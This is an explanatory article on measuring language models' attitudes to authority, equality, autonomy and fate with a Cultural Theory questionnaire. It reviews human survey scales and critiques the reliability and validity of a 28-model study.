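# Measuring the Social Worldviews of Language Models: Attitudes to Authority, Equality, Autonomy and Fate

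## Four social worldviews and what it means to measure them in a language model

A social worldview profile is a set of scores that sums up how a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, responds to statements about authority, equality, personal autonomy and fate. Researchers give the model a long questionnaire and average its answers. In the main example to date, *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Wan (2025) gave 640 statements to 28 models.

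In one step of the procedure, the model receives a single statement on obedience to authority. An invented example in the style of the questionnaire is that people should follow a supervisor's instructions even when they disagree. The prompt instructs the model to rate its agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and to add a reason. The model might return a 4 and a sentence about workplaces needing coordination, but only the number counts toward the score. The model's hierarchy score is its average rating across 160 statements, with 20 on obedience and 20 on each of seven related themes, such as dependence on rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.69.

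How much readers can learn from a figure like 3.69 depends on where the idea of "hierarchy" comes from and how they interpret the figure.

### Grid, group and the four worldviews

The idea comes from Cultural Theory, which grew out of the British anthropologist Mary Douglas's work on dirt. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she argued that people everywhere recoil from "matter out of place", meaning whatever breaks their scheme of classification. The sociologist Basil Bernstein objected that people differ. For example, a painter absorbed in his work may ignore the filth in his studio and care only about a clean palette and canvas. Douglas conceded the point, and in *Natural Symbols* (1970) she proposed a way to sort social environments by the kind of control they place on people. In *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, a late lecture that appeared online after her death, Douglas (2023)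 called that book a simple idea presented in a complicated way.

The scheme has two dimensions, group and grid. Group is how strongly a person is tied to a bounded community and how much control its other members have over that person's life. It is weak for a parishioner who attends once a year and strongest in a monastery that demands full-time commitment for life. Grid is how much rules and fixed roles bind a person. In a high-grid setting, custom or regulation settles what people eat, how they dress, where they live and how they bring up their children. In the lowest-grid setting, people have to negotiate everything as they go.

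Since either dimension can be high while the other is low, crossing them gives four combinations, each with an outlook that suits it.

| | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| High grid | Fatalism | Hierarchy |
| Low grid | Individualism | Egalitarianism |

Douglas liked domestic examples. She borrowed one from Bernstein, who contrasted families in which the youngest child goes to bed first, without discussion, with families in which the children may demand a reason and bargain over bedtime. A similar quarrel, among four housemates over a week's unwashed dishes, can illustrate all four outlooks.

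A hierarchist would blame the lapse of the rota. In this view, somebody should be in charge of the kitchen, jobs should follow from each person's place in the house, and whoever skipped a turn has broken a rule. Where grid and group are both strong, age, birth, gender or office determines who does what, and the good of the whole comes first. In an essay for The American Interest, *Natural Symbols (1973)* (2007), Douglas credited such settings with good coordination, long-term thinking and a particular strength in limiting jealousy. She also described their drawbacks, such as a Nepalese legal code of 1854 under which a high-caste man who committed a sexual offence against a low-caste woman paid an almost negligible fine, and the fine rose with the woman's caste.

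The individualist sees no need for a rota. Each of the four can wash their own plates, or whoever minds most can strike a deal with the others. Individualist culture has little grid and little group, so it relies on competition where other cultures rely on rules and loyalty. People admire courage, perseverance and success, they compete for wealth and power, and the weakest lose out. Douglas thought this culture was egalitarian in principle but too deferential to wealth to be so in practice.

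An egalitarian housemate would object both to putting one person in charge of the kitchen and to paying a poorer housemate to do the job. They would want the four to decide together and do equal shares of the work. This outlook belongs to communities with a firm outer boundary and no internal ranks, such as the sects and communes Douglas had in mind. She deduced, largely from the diagram, that a group without ranks would struggle to agree on leaders, and that its leaders would hold it together by portraying outsiders as evil. She later loosened this picture because research on fundamentalist groups in Israel showed that they took subsidies from the surrounding society and stayed on good terms with it.

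The fatalist expects the same person to end up at the sink whatever anyone decides, and would rather skip the meeting. Fatalism combines high grid with weak group, which means living under many rules without companions for support. Douglas placed prisoners and the very poor in this category, and also the Queen of England because of the protocol around her. It is the least secure of the four categories. Douglas asked how people who cannot get together could have a culture at all, and answered that they respond to a shared experience with a shared philosophy. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who built questionnaires on the theory, wondered in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* why fatalism should count as a worldview rather than a personality trait. His own scales leave it out, though Li and colleagues devoted a quarter of their statements to it.

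Douglas's 1970 scheme did not explain change or conflict. An explanation came from her work with Aaron Wildavsky, an American policy analyst who could not understand why the public had turned so angrily against nuclear power. Their *Risk and Culture* (1982) treated disputes about danger as disputes about how society should be organised. It argued that people single out the dangers whose recognition helps their own way of life. *Cultural Theory* (1990), by Wildavsky, Michael Thompson and Richard Ellis, assumed that every society contains all four cultures, and that each defines itself against the others and competes with them. It concluded from this that a society harms itself when one culture silences the rest. On that view, no quadrant is the correct one, and a high or low hierarchy score is not in itself a fault in a model.

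### From settings to persons, and from persons to models

Cultural Theory at first held that people's worldviews came from the way their social life was organised. In *Choosing Preferences by Constructing Institutions* (1987), Wildavsky traced preferences to the experience of living with other people. In *Being Fair to Hierarchists* (2003), a comment on a plan by Kahan and a colleague to survey attitudes to gun control, Douglas insisted that the method begins with the demands of organisation. She called individual visions of an ideal world "ephemeral, and therefore irrelevant" to the analysis. Tansey and O'Riordan had already complained in *Cultural theory and risk* (1999) that the urge to "test" the theory had drawn too much attention to the four-way typology and led people to misread it.

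Around 1990, Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, began scoring individuals. He used survey answers from residents of San Francisco and Oakland to build scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and a fatalism scale followed in 1992. Each respondent received a score on each scale. Agreeing with "I'm for my country, right or wrong" counted towards hierarchy, and agreeing with "Cooperating with others rarely works" counted towards fatalism.

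The scales had a mixed record. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998), in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, gave a questionnaire to 129 residents of Norwich and found that cultural biases explained far less of the variation in how people saw risks than the perceived qualities of the risks did. The comparison somewhat favours those qualities, because they are already judgements about the risk in question. Kahan reviewed a more awkward finding, that people often scored high on rival scales at once. Douglas had defined the four cultures as incompatible, so the theory makes no definite prediction about a person who scores as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. To fix this, Kahan used two scales, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so that everyone lands on a single point. Li and colleagues kept four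 separate scores, so a model can score high on two outlooks that Douglas regarded as opposed.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether people have stable worldviews to measure. The anthropologist Steve Rayner suggested that outlooks belong to institutions and that people "flit like butterflies from context to context", taking up and dropping outlooks as they go. Kahan doubted this, arguing that the people who fought over nuclear power did not change sides between home and work. He proposed to settle the question by randomly assigning people to different institutions and observing whether their views changed, but he knew of nobody who had tried. A rough version of that experiment is easy to run on a language model, since a researcher can describe a different setting in the prompt and present the same statement again.

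Douglas thought that worldviews come from living arrangements, but a model has no elders, no rank and no community that could expel it. Li and colleagues adopted the four outlooks as a classification of attitudes without Douglas's account of what produces them, so any regularity in a model's answers needs another explanation.

Training is a plausible explanation for why a language model agrees with some social statements more than others. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, including many arguments about bosses, laws, taxes and luck. This makes some replies to a statement about obedience more probable than others. Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare answers, and the training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely. If those people tend to favour replies that sound fair-minded and encouraging,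 the model should agree more often with statements about fairness and less often with statements about helplessness. This could happen without the model weighing the question as a citizen would. Li and colleagues attributed the differences between models to training and architecture, but they compared finished models and ran no controlled test of either cause.

### The terms of measurement

Most of the arguments about model profiles turn on a handful of terms from questionnaire research. The examples below are invented.

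| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One statement or scenario in a questionnaire | "Employees should obey their managers." |
| Likert scale | A graded answer scale, here from 1 to 5 with midpoint 3 | A 4 means agreement, short of strong agreement |
| Forward-keyed item | Agreement counts for the measured trait | "Employees should obey their managers", in a hierarchy scale |
| Reverse-keyed item | Agreement counts against the measured trait | "Employees should question orders before following them" |
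| Response bias | A tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says | A model gives a 4 to both statements about employees |
| Trait | A lasting disposition that shows itself across different questions and situations | Someone defers to the referee, the doctor and the boss alike |
| Reliability | How consistent a set of measurements is, whatever it measures | Bathroom scales that show three kilos too many every morning are reliable |
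| Validity | Whether a score measures what its makers say it measures | A hierarchy score that tracks eagerness to agree is not valid |

Before averaging, a researcher has to flip the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting each from 6 on a five-point scale, so that a 4 becomes a 2. The model that gave a 4 to both statements about employees then averages 3, and its tendency to agree cancels out. If both items had been forward-keyed, the same tendency would have produced an average of 4 and looked like respect for authority.

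In the standard view, as Kahan describes it, a worldview is an unobserved disposition and the items are its observable indicators. Li and colleagues call attitudes "implicit" in this sense. Each question openly asks the model to agree or disagree with a social statement, but no single answer shows the model's general leaning, so the researcher infers it from many answers together. Psychologists often use "implicit" differently, for attitudes they detect by indirect means such as reaction times, so readers used to that meaning could easily mistake the profiles for something more covert.

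### What a hierarchy score of 3.69 could show

On the most modest reading, GPT-4o's score of 3.69 only records the average rating the model gave these statements under this prompt. To support that claim, a researcher needs the exact model version, the wording of the prompt and statements, the run settings and the raw ratings. Validity hardly matters here, because the claim is only about the answers themselves.

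People who describe a model as mildly hierarchical usually expect it to express similar views tomorrow, in response to reworded or reverse-keyed statements, in another language, or after the prompt has assigned it a role. Each of these changes needs its own test. Running the identical prompt a hundred times would show how much the answers vary by chance, but not how they change with the wording. For comparisons between models, the order of the scores matters more than their level. If one model scores higher than another under every condition, the comparison holds even if both scores change.

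The most ambitious reading of a score is that the model has a lasting disposition that also guides its behaviour outside questionnaires. If so, the score should predict that behaviour. For example, a model with a high hierarchy score should be more likely than a low-scoring one to advise a nurse to follow a doctor's questionable order, or should write more ranks and permissions into the rules of a new club. Testing this reading requires tasks like these, because agreement with more statements would only show that answers to the statements are correlated. The tasks also need to vary, since the wording of a single kind of task might be enough to produce the expected behaviour.

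Li and colleagues use language that fits all of these readings. They call the profiles "intrinsic" and conclude that models have "stable yet adjustable" structures of social thought. All their evidence comes from questionnaire ratings, and they did not test conduct. They did vary the prompt, telling models that other people would see their answers or had agreed or disagreed with them, which shows something about whether the answers hold up under those conditions. They are more cautious in their limitations than in their conclusions, granting that questionnaires may miss things that open-ended dialogue would bring out, and that they speak of changes in attitude "only metaphorically".

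## Turning the four worldviews into questionnaire items

Researchers had been putting the four worldviews into questionnaires for about 35 years before Li and colleagues gave one to language models. Most of that work was about people's fears of things like nuclear power, crime and pollution, and the results disappointed many who had hoped to test Cultural Theory this way. Several of the difficulties they ran into could also affect a questionnaire for models.

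### Dake's four scales and Kahan's two axes

Karl Dake built his first scales from surveys not designed to test Cultural Theory, choosing political-attitude items that seemed to fit each worldview. According to Kahan, this gave him eight items each for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and the later fatalism scale had five. A respondent could score high on all four scales, low on all four, or anything in between.

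Kahan's two axes rule that out, because agreeing with an egalitarian statement lowers a person's hierarchy score and agreeing with a communitarian statement lowers their individualism score.

| Outlook | Sample item from Dake's scales | Sample item from Kahan's scales |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "The law is the true embodiment of eternal justice." | "The women's rights movement has gone too far." |
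| Egalitarianism | "Racial injustice is a very serious problem in society today." | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." |
| Individualism | "In this country, the most able rise to the top." | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." |
| Communitarianism | No scale | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |
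| Fatalism | "I have often been treated unfairly." | No scale |

Kahan's full questionnaire has 13 items on hierarchy versus egalitarianism and 17 on individualism versus communitarianism. A short version has six items per axis, three for each end. Respondents choose from four or six grades of agreement, so they can't pick a neutral midpoint.

Suppose someone agrees both that the women's rights movement has gone too far and that discrimination against minorities is still serious. On Kahan's single axis from hierarchy to egalitarianism, those answers cancel out, and the person scores near the middle, like someone with no strong view on either subject. Separate scales would distinguish the two people, because the first person's answers would raise both their hierarchy and egalitarianism scores.

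Measuring worldviews on two axes leaves fatalism without its own scale, and Kahan puts "hierarchical individualists" in the corner of Douglas's diagram where fatalists would be. His example is the cowboy from the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but rules over ranch hands, a wife and children who all have fixed roles. The cowboy is not a fatalist, because he has plenty of control over his life. Kahan also points out that Wildavsky left fatalism out of his own writing on risk, perhaps because it puzzled him too.

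Li and colleagues kept separate scores for the worldviews, as Dake did, so the track record of Dake's scales is the more relevant one for judging their questionnaire.

### How the scales fared with people

Dake published no reliability figures, so other researchers calculated them. For *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (1998), Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris gave 20 of his items, five for each worldview, to a representative sample of 1,022 French people. Cronbach's alpha was 0.44 for egalitarianism, 0.56 for fatalism, 0.57 for individualism and 0.60 for hierarchy, all below the 0.70 that researchers often treat as the minimum for a usable scale.

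Translation might have caused the low alphas, so Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, tried the American wording from Dake's dissertation on 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. The alphas were higher but still modest, at 0.60 for hierarchy, 0.69 for egalitarianism and 0.73 for individualism. Kahan's scales are more reliable in US samples. Alphas for the full version consistently exceed 0.70, and those for the short version reach 0.76 for individualism against communitarianism and 0.84 for hierarchy against egalitarianism.

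Some of the French items were unexpectedly related to scales other than their own. Brenot and colleagues used "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" as a reverse-keyed item for egalitarianism. It had almost no correlation with three of the four other egalitarian items, but it correlated at 0.38 with the hierarchy scale and 0.37 with the fatalism scale. A hierarchy item stating that society should reward people according to their position was more closely associated with the individualist items.

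The hierarchy and individualism scales were also positively correlated (0.49). Those two worldviews are in opposite corners of Douglas's diagram, so people who agree with one should tend to reject the other. Dake had found the same problem in California.

In their long report on the Norwich survey, *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) described swapping items in and out until the four scales separated better, though individualism still overlapped with the other three. They then counted how many of their 129 respondents scored above the midpoint of 3 on one scale and below it on the rest, as everyone would if the scheme sorted people neatly. Only 14% did: 14 egalitarians, three hierarchists, one individualist and no fatalists. Almost everyone else scored above 3 on at least two scales.

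Classifying respondents was difficult partly because the sample, on average, agreed with three rival worldviews at once. The average scores were 3.8 for hierarchy, 3.7 for egalitarianism, 3.4 for individualism and 2.3 for fatalism. Marris and colleagues therefore compared each person's scores with the sample averages instead of the scale's midpoint. A strict rule, which required one score at least half a point above average and the other three below average, classified 16% of people. Two looser rules classified 32% and 46%, so even the loosest left more than half the respondents unclassified.

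Marris and colleagues noted in Dake's defence that he had never meant his questionnaire to sort individuals into types. They also ran focus groups with some of the people they could classify under the loosest rule, and found that these people's views matched the theory's descriptions very closely. The theory may therefore describe a minority accurately, while most people hold a mixture of worldviews.

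On average, the French respondents agreed with the egalitarian, individualist and hierarchical items and were less favourable to the fatalist ones. Brenot and colleagues noted similar averages in Sweden, Brazil and Britain, and suspected that the pattern came from the questionnaire more than from the French. It is easier to agree that racism is a serious problem than that nobody deserves trust. Models that favour equality and reject fatalism might be responding to the same difference between the items.

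### The dispute over explained variance

The human scales were mainly meant to predict which dangers worry people. Researchers measured success by explained variance, the share of the differences between people's risk ratings that their worldview scores account for. In Norwich the strongest single correlation was 0.34, which gives 11% when squared. In France the four scores together explained at most 6.3% of the variance for any of 20 risks. Among Sjöberg's American respondents, worldview scores explained an average of 9.3% for general concerns about society, such as poverty, and 3.4% for specific risks from technology and the environment.

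Sjöberg thought that better questionnaires could not have saved Cultural Theory. Earlier studies, mainly European, had explained about 5% of the variance, and he calculated that correcting for the unreliability of the scales would raise this only to 7%. He concluded that the theory "simply is wrong" as an account of why people differ over risk.

Marris and colleagues put more weight on the pattern of the correlations than on their size. Of the 260 correlations they tested between worldviews and risk ratings, 77 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. They also made 25 predictions in advance, and 18 held. For example, higher egalitarian scores correlated with greater concern about nuclear power and the ozone layer, and higher hierarchy scores with greater concern about mugging and terrorism.

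Sjöberg replied that statistical significance is a poor guide to how much a theory explains, and that quoting the highest figure from a long list makes the scales look better than they are. He added that gender or education might account for correlations this weak. In the French data, though, Brenot and colleagues found that worldview scores still improved the predictions for 16 of the 20 risks after controlling for sex, age, social class and other background variables. The improvement was small. For terrorism, background variables alone explained 7.6% of the variance, and adding the worldviews raised this to 10.6%.

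Other defenders, Tansey and O'Riordan among them, separate the theory from the questionnaires. Brenot and colleagues stressed that they were testing Dake's instrument, and that its failure need not refute the theory. Kahan responded to the poor results abroad by arguing that an item measures a worldview only if respondents take it to mean what its author meant. He saw no reason why a Swede or a Brazilian should react to an American complaint about "welfare cheats" as an American would. He expected his own scales to do badly if somebody simply translated them. His team had developed them over several years by interviewing Americans and trying out successive versions.

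Neither kind of scale has proved clearly better. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, found that sets of items in Dake's tradition explained more of the variance in risk judgements after controlling for demographic differences, but short paragraphs describing each outlook were better at distinguishing individualists from hierarchists. No measure was consistently best at predicting whether a worldview would go with more or less concern about a risk.

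The pattern that Marris and colleagues found is too regular to be noise, though Sjöberg is right that it is weak. Such a pattern can support a claim about the average of thousands of people, but it's a poor basis for describing one respondent, which is what a worldview profile of a single model does.

The human studies at least compared the scores with something other than more attitude statements. Marris and colleagues asked people which organisations they belonged to, and found that higher egalitarian scores were associated with membership of environmental groups and trade unions. They also asked respondents to imagine working for a company that had to make two people redundant. Fatalists were more likely to answer that, whatever happened, they would be unable to influence the decision. Li and colleagues' validation includes no such checks.

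### The 32 sub-dimensions

Li and colleagues wrote entirely new items. Their Social Worldview Taxonomy (SWT) divides each of the four worldviews into eight sub-dimensions, and the Social Worldview Questionnaire (SWQ) has 20 statements for each sub-dimension, 640 in total.

| Worldview | What its eight sub-dimensions cover |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Obedience to authority; dependence on rules; liking for order; a stable social structure; the legitimacy of authority; centralized power; responsibility within a hierarchy; fixed social roles |
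| Egalitarianism | Empathy for vulnerable groups; fair distribution; social justice; collaboration for shared benefit; collective responsibility; sensitivity to gaps in power; sensitivity to oppression by hierarchies; sensitivity to social conflict |
| Individualism | Risk-taking; competition; freedom of choice; independent decisions; responsibility for oneself; striving for success; resistance to institutional constraints; crediting success to individual effort |
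| Fatalism | Belief in fate; helplessness; passive acceptance; acceptance of social inequality; a weak sense of agency; external attribution; dislike of social change; social indifference |

The finer division can show, for example, that a model favours clear rules but objects to concentrated power, which a single hierarchy score would hide. The themes are also less dated than Dake's items, which asked Americans about military preparedness and whether the police should listen in on telephone calls.

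Several sub-dimensions are awkward fits, though. Risk-taking, for example, doesn't fit neatly under individualism. Cultural Theory uses worldviews to explain which particular dangers people fear, which is different from a general taste for risk. Theorists expected individualists to be relaxed about the ozone layer and anxious about war, because war disrupts trade and bargaining, though the prediction about war failed in Norwich. One can make a case for including risk-taking, since Douglas described a culture that admires courage and competition, but neither Dake nor Kahan put an item about enjoying risk into an individualism scale. Including such items also makes it harder to test whether individualist models play down dangers, because the individualism score already partly measures their attitude to risk.

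Social indifference is a doubtful part of fatalism. Prisoners may think complaining is pointless and still care a great deal about prison conditions. Norwich respondents with higher fatalism scores tended to be more concerned about mugging and AIDS, and to agree more that big corporations cause most of the evil in the world.

Other themes could belong to two worldviews. A convinced hierarchist would accept social inequality and dislike social change, but Li and colleagues treat both attitudes as fatalist. External attribution, which means explaining what happens to people by outside causes, could fit egalitarianism as well as fatalism. An egalitarian who blames poverty on an unfair economy attributes it to outside causes without thinking it inevitable. Overlaps like these can make scores on different worldviews correlate for reasons that have little to do with the respondent.

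Much of the egalitarian list is also hard to reject. Few respondents will oppose empathy, fairness or collaboration, and a statement that everybody accepts does little to distinguish between respondents. Dake's egalitarian scale at least included an item that would cost some people money, about shifting the tax burden onto corporations and people with large incomes.

### Four agents from one model

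Li and colleagues automated the writing of the items because they considered manual work slow and prone to subjective bias. They ran four agents in sequence, each of them OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions.

1. The writing agent produced 20 distinct statements for a sub-dimension, all suitable for a five-point scale of agreement.
2. The alignment agent rated how well each statement matched its sub-dimension, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong). It flagged anything below 3 and gave a brief justification.
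3. The clarity agent gave each statement a 1 if a respondent could clearly answer it on the scale and a 0 if it was ambiguous or asked two things at once.
4. The refinement agent rewrote the flagged statements.

In an invented example for "dependence on rules", the writing agent might propose "Clear rules keep society stable, and people should report anyone who breaks them." A model could accept the first half and reject the second, so the clarity agent should give the item a 0. The refinement agent might then shorten it to "People should report anyone who breaks a rule."

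The filter for fit was not very demanding, since a statement rated 3 out of 5 passed without revision. Li and colleagues required rewritten statements to have a probability of at least 0.9 of being both well aligned and clear, but they did not explain how they derived that probability from a rating of 1 to 5 and a score of 0 or 1.

The description of the writing agent's instructions doesn't mention reverse-keyed items. Kahan's short scales, by contrast, have equal numbers of statements for each end of each axis. If the SWQ has no reverse-keyed items, its scores don't correct for a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

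Because GPT-4o was used at every stage, it could write a skewed idea of fatalism into a statement and then approve the statement for the same reason. GPT-4o and its smaller relative GPT-4o mini were also among the 28 models that answered the finished questionnaire. Familiar phrasing might make GPT-4o's answers more consistent or more favourable than those of other models. Li and colleagues did not test for this. One test would be to have models from several companies write parallel sets of statements and check whether the tested models rank in the same order on each set.

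### What the human ratings show

Expert annotators then read all 640 statements and judged whether each one fit its intended worldview and whether it was clear. On average, 98.0% passed on fit and 99.7% on clarity. The lowest rate for any worldview was 93.1%, for the fit of the egalitarian statements, and all the others were at least 98.8%.

Each worldview had 160 statements, so these percentages correspond to 13 statements that failed on fit, 11 of them egalitarian, and two that failed on clarity. Li and colleagues did not say whether they replaced these statements, how many annotators took part, or how often the annotators agreed.

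The ratings are good evidence that the statements are readable and on topic. Li and colleagues also found that the typical statement has 18 to 20 words in all four worldviews, so length is unlikely to explain differences between the scores.

Asking whether a statement fits hierarchy is a lenient test, since the same statement might fit fatalism just as well. In a stricter test, annotators would see all 640 statements in shuffled order and decide which worldview each belongs to. Li and colleagues define a statistic of roughly this kind, which compares the labels from their automated process with labels from people, and they set 90% as the passing mark. However, they don't report a figure under that statistic's name.

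Even a perfect result on the harder test would be evidence only about the items' wording. The equal-rights statement in the French survey reads like a natural reverse-keyed item for egalitarianism, and an annotator would probably have approved it. Researchers found the problem only when they looked at how people's answers to it correlated with their other answers.

### Why an alpha of 0.994 says little

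Li and colleagues' statistical evidence is Cronbach's alpha, which they give as 0.9945 for hierarchy, 0.9939 for egalitarianism, 0.9943 for individualism and 0.9953 for fatalism. They call this "exceptional reliability". The formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_Y^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If respondents who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly, the totals spread further apart and alpha moves towards 1.

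The role of questionnaire length is easier to see in a simplified case. If all items have the same variance and their average correlation is $\bar r$, the variance of the totals is $k\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\bar r]$, and the formula reduces to

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 160 items and an average correlation of 0.53, this gives 84.8 / 85.27, or 0.994. So items that are only moderately correlated can produce the reported figure.

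The same formula can show how the human scales would change if they had 160 items with the same average correlation as their existing items. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published alphas.

| Scale | Items | Published alpha | Implied average correlation | Alpha with 160 such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism, Brenot and colleagues | 5 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
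| Hierarchy, Sjöberg | 8 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Hierarchy against egalitarianism, short form, Kahan | 6 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Hierarchy, Li and colleagues | 160 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The weakest French scale has five items and falls far below the usual 0.70 threshold for reliability, but it would look excellent with 160 items. At that length, almost any set of loosely related statements passes the threshold, so passing it means very little. The implied correlation of 0.53 is more informative, and is well above the French figures and slightly above Kahan's.

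A correlation of that size can have several causes. The models may really differ in how far their answers favour hierarchy. The statements may also repeat one another, which is likely when one model writes 20 sentences on obedience, even if it is told to keep them distinct. Brenot and colleagues warned that very high alphas can come from items that reword a single question. If agreement always counts as favouring hierarchy, differences in how readily the models agree would also raise the correlation.

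Li and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the correlation from the answers of all 28 models, a smaller group or repeated runs. If they used all 28, which range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, a few very small models with unusual habits of answering could account for much of the correlation.

Alpha also cannot show that the questionnaire measures four different things, let alone 32. Li and colleagues report one alpha per worldview and none for the sub-dimensions. It would be useful to compare correlations within a worldview with correlations across worldviews. Brenot and colleagues did this for their 20 items and found correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 within a scale and usually below 0.1 between scales. If hierarchy statements in the SWQ correlate with fatalism statements almost as strongly as with one another, the four scores largely repeat the same information.

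Confirmatory factor analysis is the standard method for testing such a structure. The researcher specifies in advance which items should go together, then measures how well that arrangement reproduces the observed correlations. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) applied it to both kinds of human scale in *Cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures*, using a national online panel in the United States.

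Li and colleagues also describe the method, defining four measures of fit and giving the usual thresholds: at least 0.90 for the comparative fit index and the Tucker-Lewis index, and at most 0.08 for RMSEA and SRMR, two measures of the remaining error. However, they report no values for any of the four in their account of the validation. With 640 statements and 28 models as respondents, an analysis of single statements would have had nearly 23 items per respondent, far too many to be dependable.

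Outside researchers could run several of the missing checks if they had the statements and the raw answers. Li and colleagues promise in a footnote that their code and data "will be released to the community", but give no date or link. With only the list of statements, researchers could count the reverse-keyed items and look for near-duplicates.

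## How the tested models scored, and how far apart they are

Li and colleagues gave every model a prompt that requires a fixed format, with the rating before the reason. Language models write text in order, so the written reason can't have influenced the rating. The prompt labels only the two ends of the scale, so a 3 could mean a neutral view or a refusal to take sides.

Each model seems to have rated each statement only once per prompt. Li and colleagues report how much a model's average score on a worldview changed between prompts, and the changes are whole multiples of 1/160. Single whole-number ratings of 160 statements would produce such multiples, while averages over several runs would usually give finer fractions.

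### The 28 models

The models come from nine families and all date from 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published SWQ results for newer models, so the scores are for models that are now well behind the best available.

Li and colleagues report full results for nine models, which they describe as the largest in each family. For each of the other 19, they calculated the Pearson correlation between its ratings and those of its family's main model, separately for each worldview. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

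A correlation doesn't measure differences in the overall level of the ratings. If a small Qwen model rated every statement one point lower than Qwen2.5 72B, the correlation would be 1, although the two profiles would be a point apart on every worldview. The abstract describes "distinct cognitive profiles" found by analysing 28 models, but the published profiles cover nine.

### Nine similar profiles

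The table gives each model's average rating under the basic prompt, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Model | Hierarchy | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.69 (3.52–3.87) | 4.53 (4.40–4.65) | 4.13 (4.01–4.25) | 2.94 (2.79–3.08) |
| GLM-4 9B (Zhipu AI) | 3.66 (3.53–3.79) | 4.34 (4.23–4.45) | 3.91 (3.80–4.02) | 2.91 (2.81–3.00) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 3.64 (3.46–3.83) | 4.51 (4.38–4.64) | 4.21 (4.07–4.35) | 2.92 (2.76–3.09) |
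| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 3.62 (3.45–3.80) | 4.56 (4.44–4.69) | 4.19 (4.08–4.30) | 2.83 (2.69–2.98) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 3.59 (3.42–3.76) | 4.47 (4.35–4.59) | 4.04 (3.93–4.15) | 3.09 (2.99–3.19) |
| InternLM2.5 20B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 3.53 (3.43–3.64) | 4.22 (4.11–4.33) | 3.90 (3.80–4.00) | 3.06 (3.01–3.12) |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 3.46 (3.32–3.59) | 4.23 (4.12–4.34) | 3.96 (3.86–4.07) | 2.88 (2.78–2.97) |
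| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 3.44 (3.25–3.64) | 4.41 (4.26–4.55) | 4.21 (4.10–4.33) | 2.57 (2.41–2.72) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 3.44 (3.25–3.63) | 4.42 (4.29–4.56) | 4.04 (3.90–4.17) | 2.81 (2.66–2.96) |

All nine models scored highest on egalitarianism, followed by individualism, hierarchy and fatalism. Each model's average is above the midpoint of 3 on the first three. The highest- and lowest-scoring models differ by 0.25 on hierarchy, 0.31 on individualism, 0.34 on egalitarianism and 0.52 on fatalism. The gap between a model's egalitarianism and fatalism scores is far larger, ranging from 1.16 for InternLM to 1.84 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

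GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash differ on hierarchy by a total of 40 rating points over 160 statements. This gap could arise if GPT-4o answered 4 where Gemini answered 3 on a quarter of the statements, and both rated the rest the same.

Most of the models' confidence intervals overlap. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, all overlap on hierarchy, 28 on egalitarianism, 27 on individualism and 23 on fatalism. Gemini 2.0 Flash is in six of the 13 pairs that don't overlap on fatalism.

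Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ, because they rated the same statements. A statement that hardly anyone would accept lowers both averages and widens both intervals, even if the models rate it the same. Subtracting one model's rating from the other's on each statement removes this shared variation. When Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's egalitarianism ratings under two prompts this way, the interval around the difference was 0.07 wide, while the interval around its score was 0.25 wide. The interval would narrow less for two different models, because they would agree less closely than one model does with itself, but some of the modest gaps in the table may well be real.

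The differences between the models fit Cultural Theory badly. Scores on rival worldviews should correlate negatively, but across the nine models egalitarianism and individualism correlate positively, at about 0.8 (calculated from the table). Egalitarianism and hierarchy also correlate positively, at about 0.5, though nine models are too few to conclude much from that figure. The models seem to differ less in worldview than in how strongly they agree with statements they all accept. InternLM, for example, has the lowest score on both egalitarianism and individualism.

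### Scores near the midpoint

Li and colleagues conclude that support for fatalism is low in all the models. It's the worldview they favour least, but most of them score too close to the midpoint of 3 to be said to reject it. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 2.57, is more than a quarter of a point below the midpoint. The intervals for Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma also end just below 3, and GLM's ends at 3.00. Those for GPT-4o, Llama and Phi-4 include the midpoint, and InternLM's lies slightly above it.

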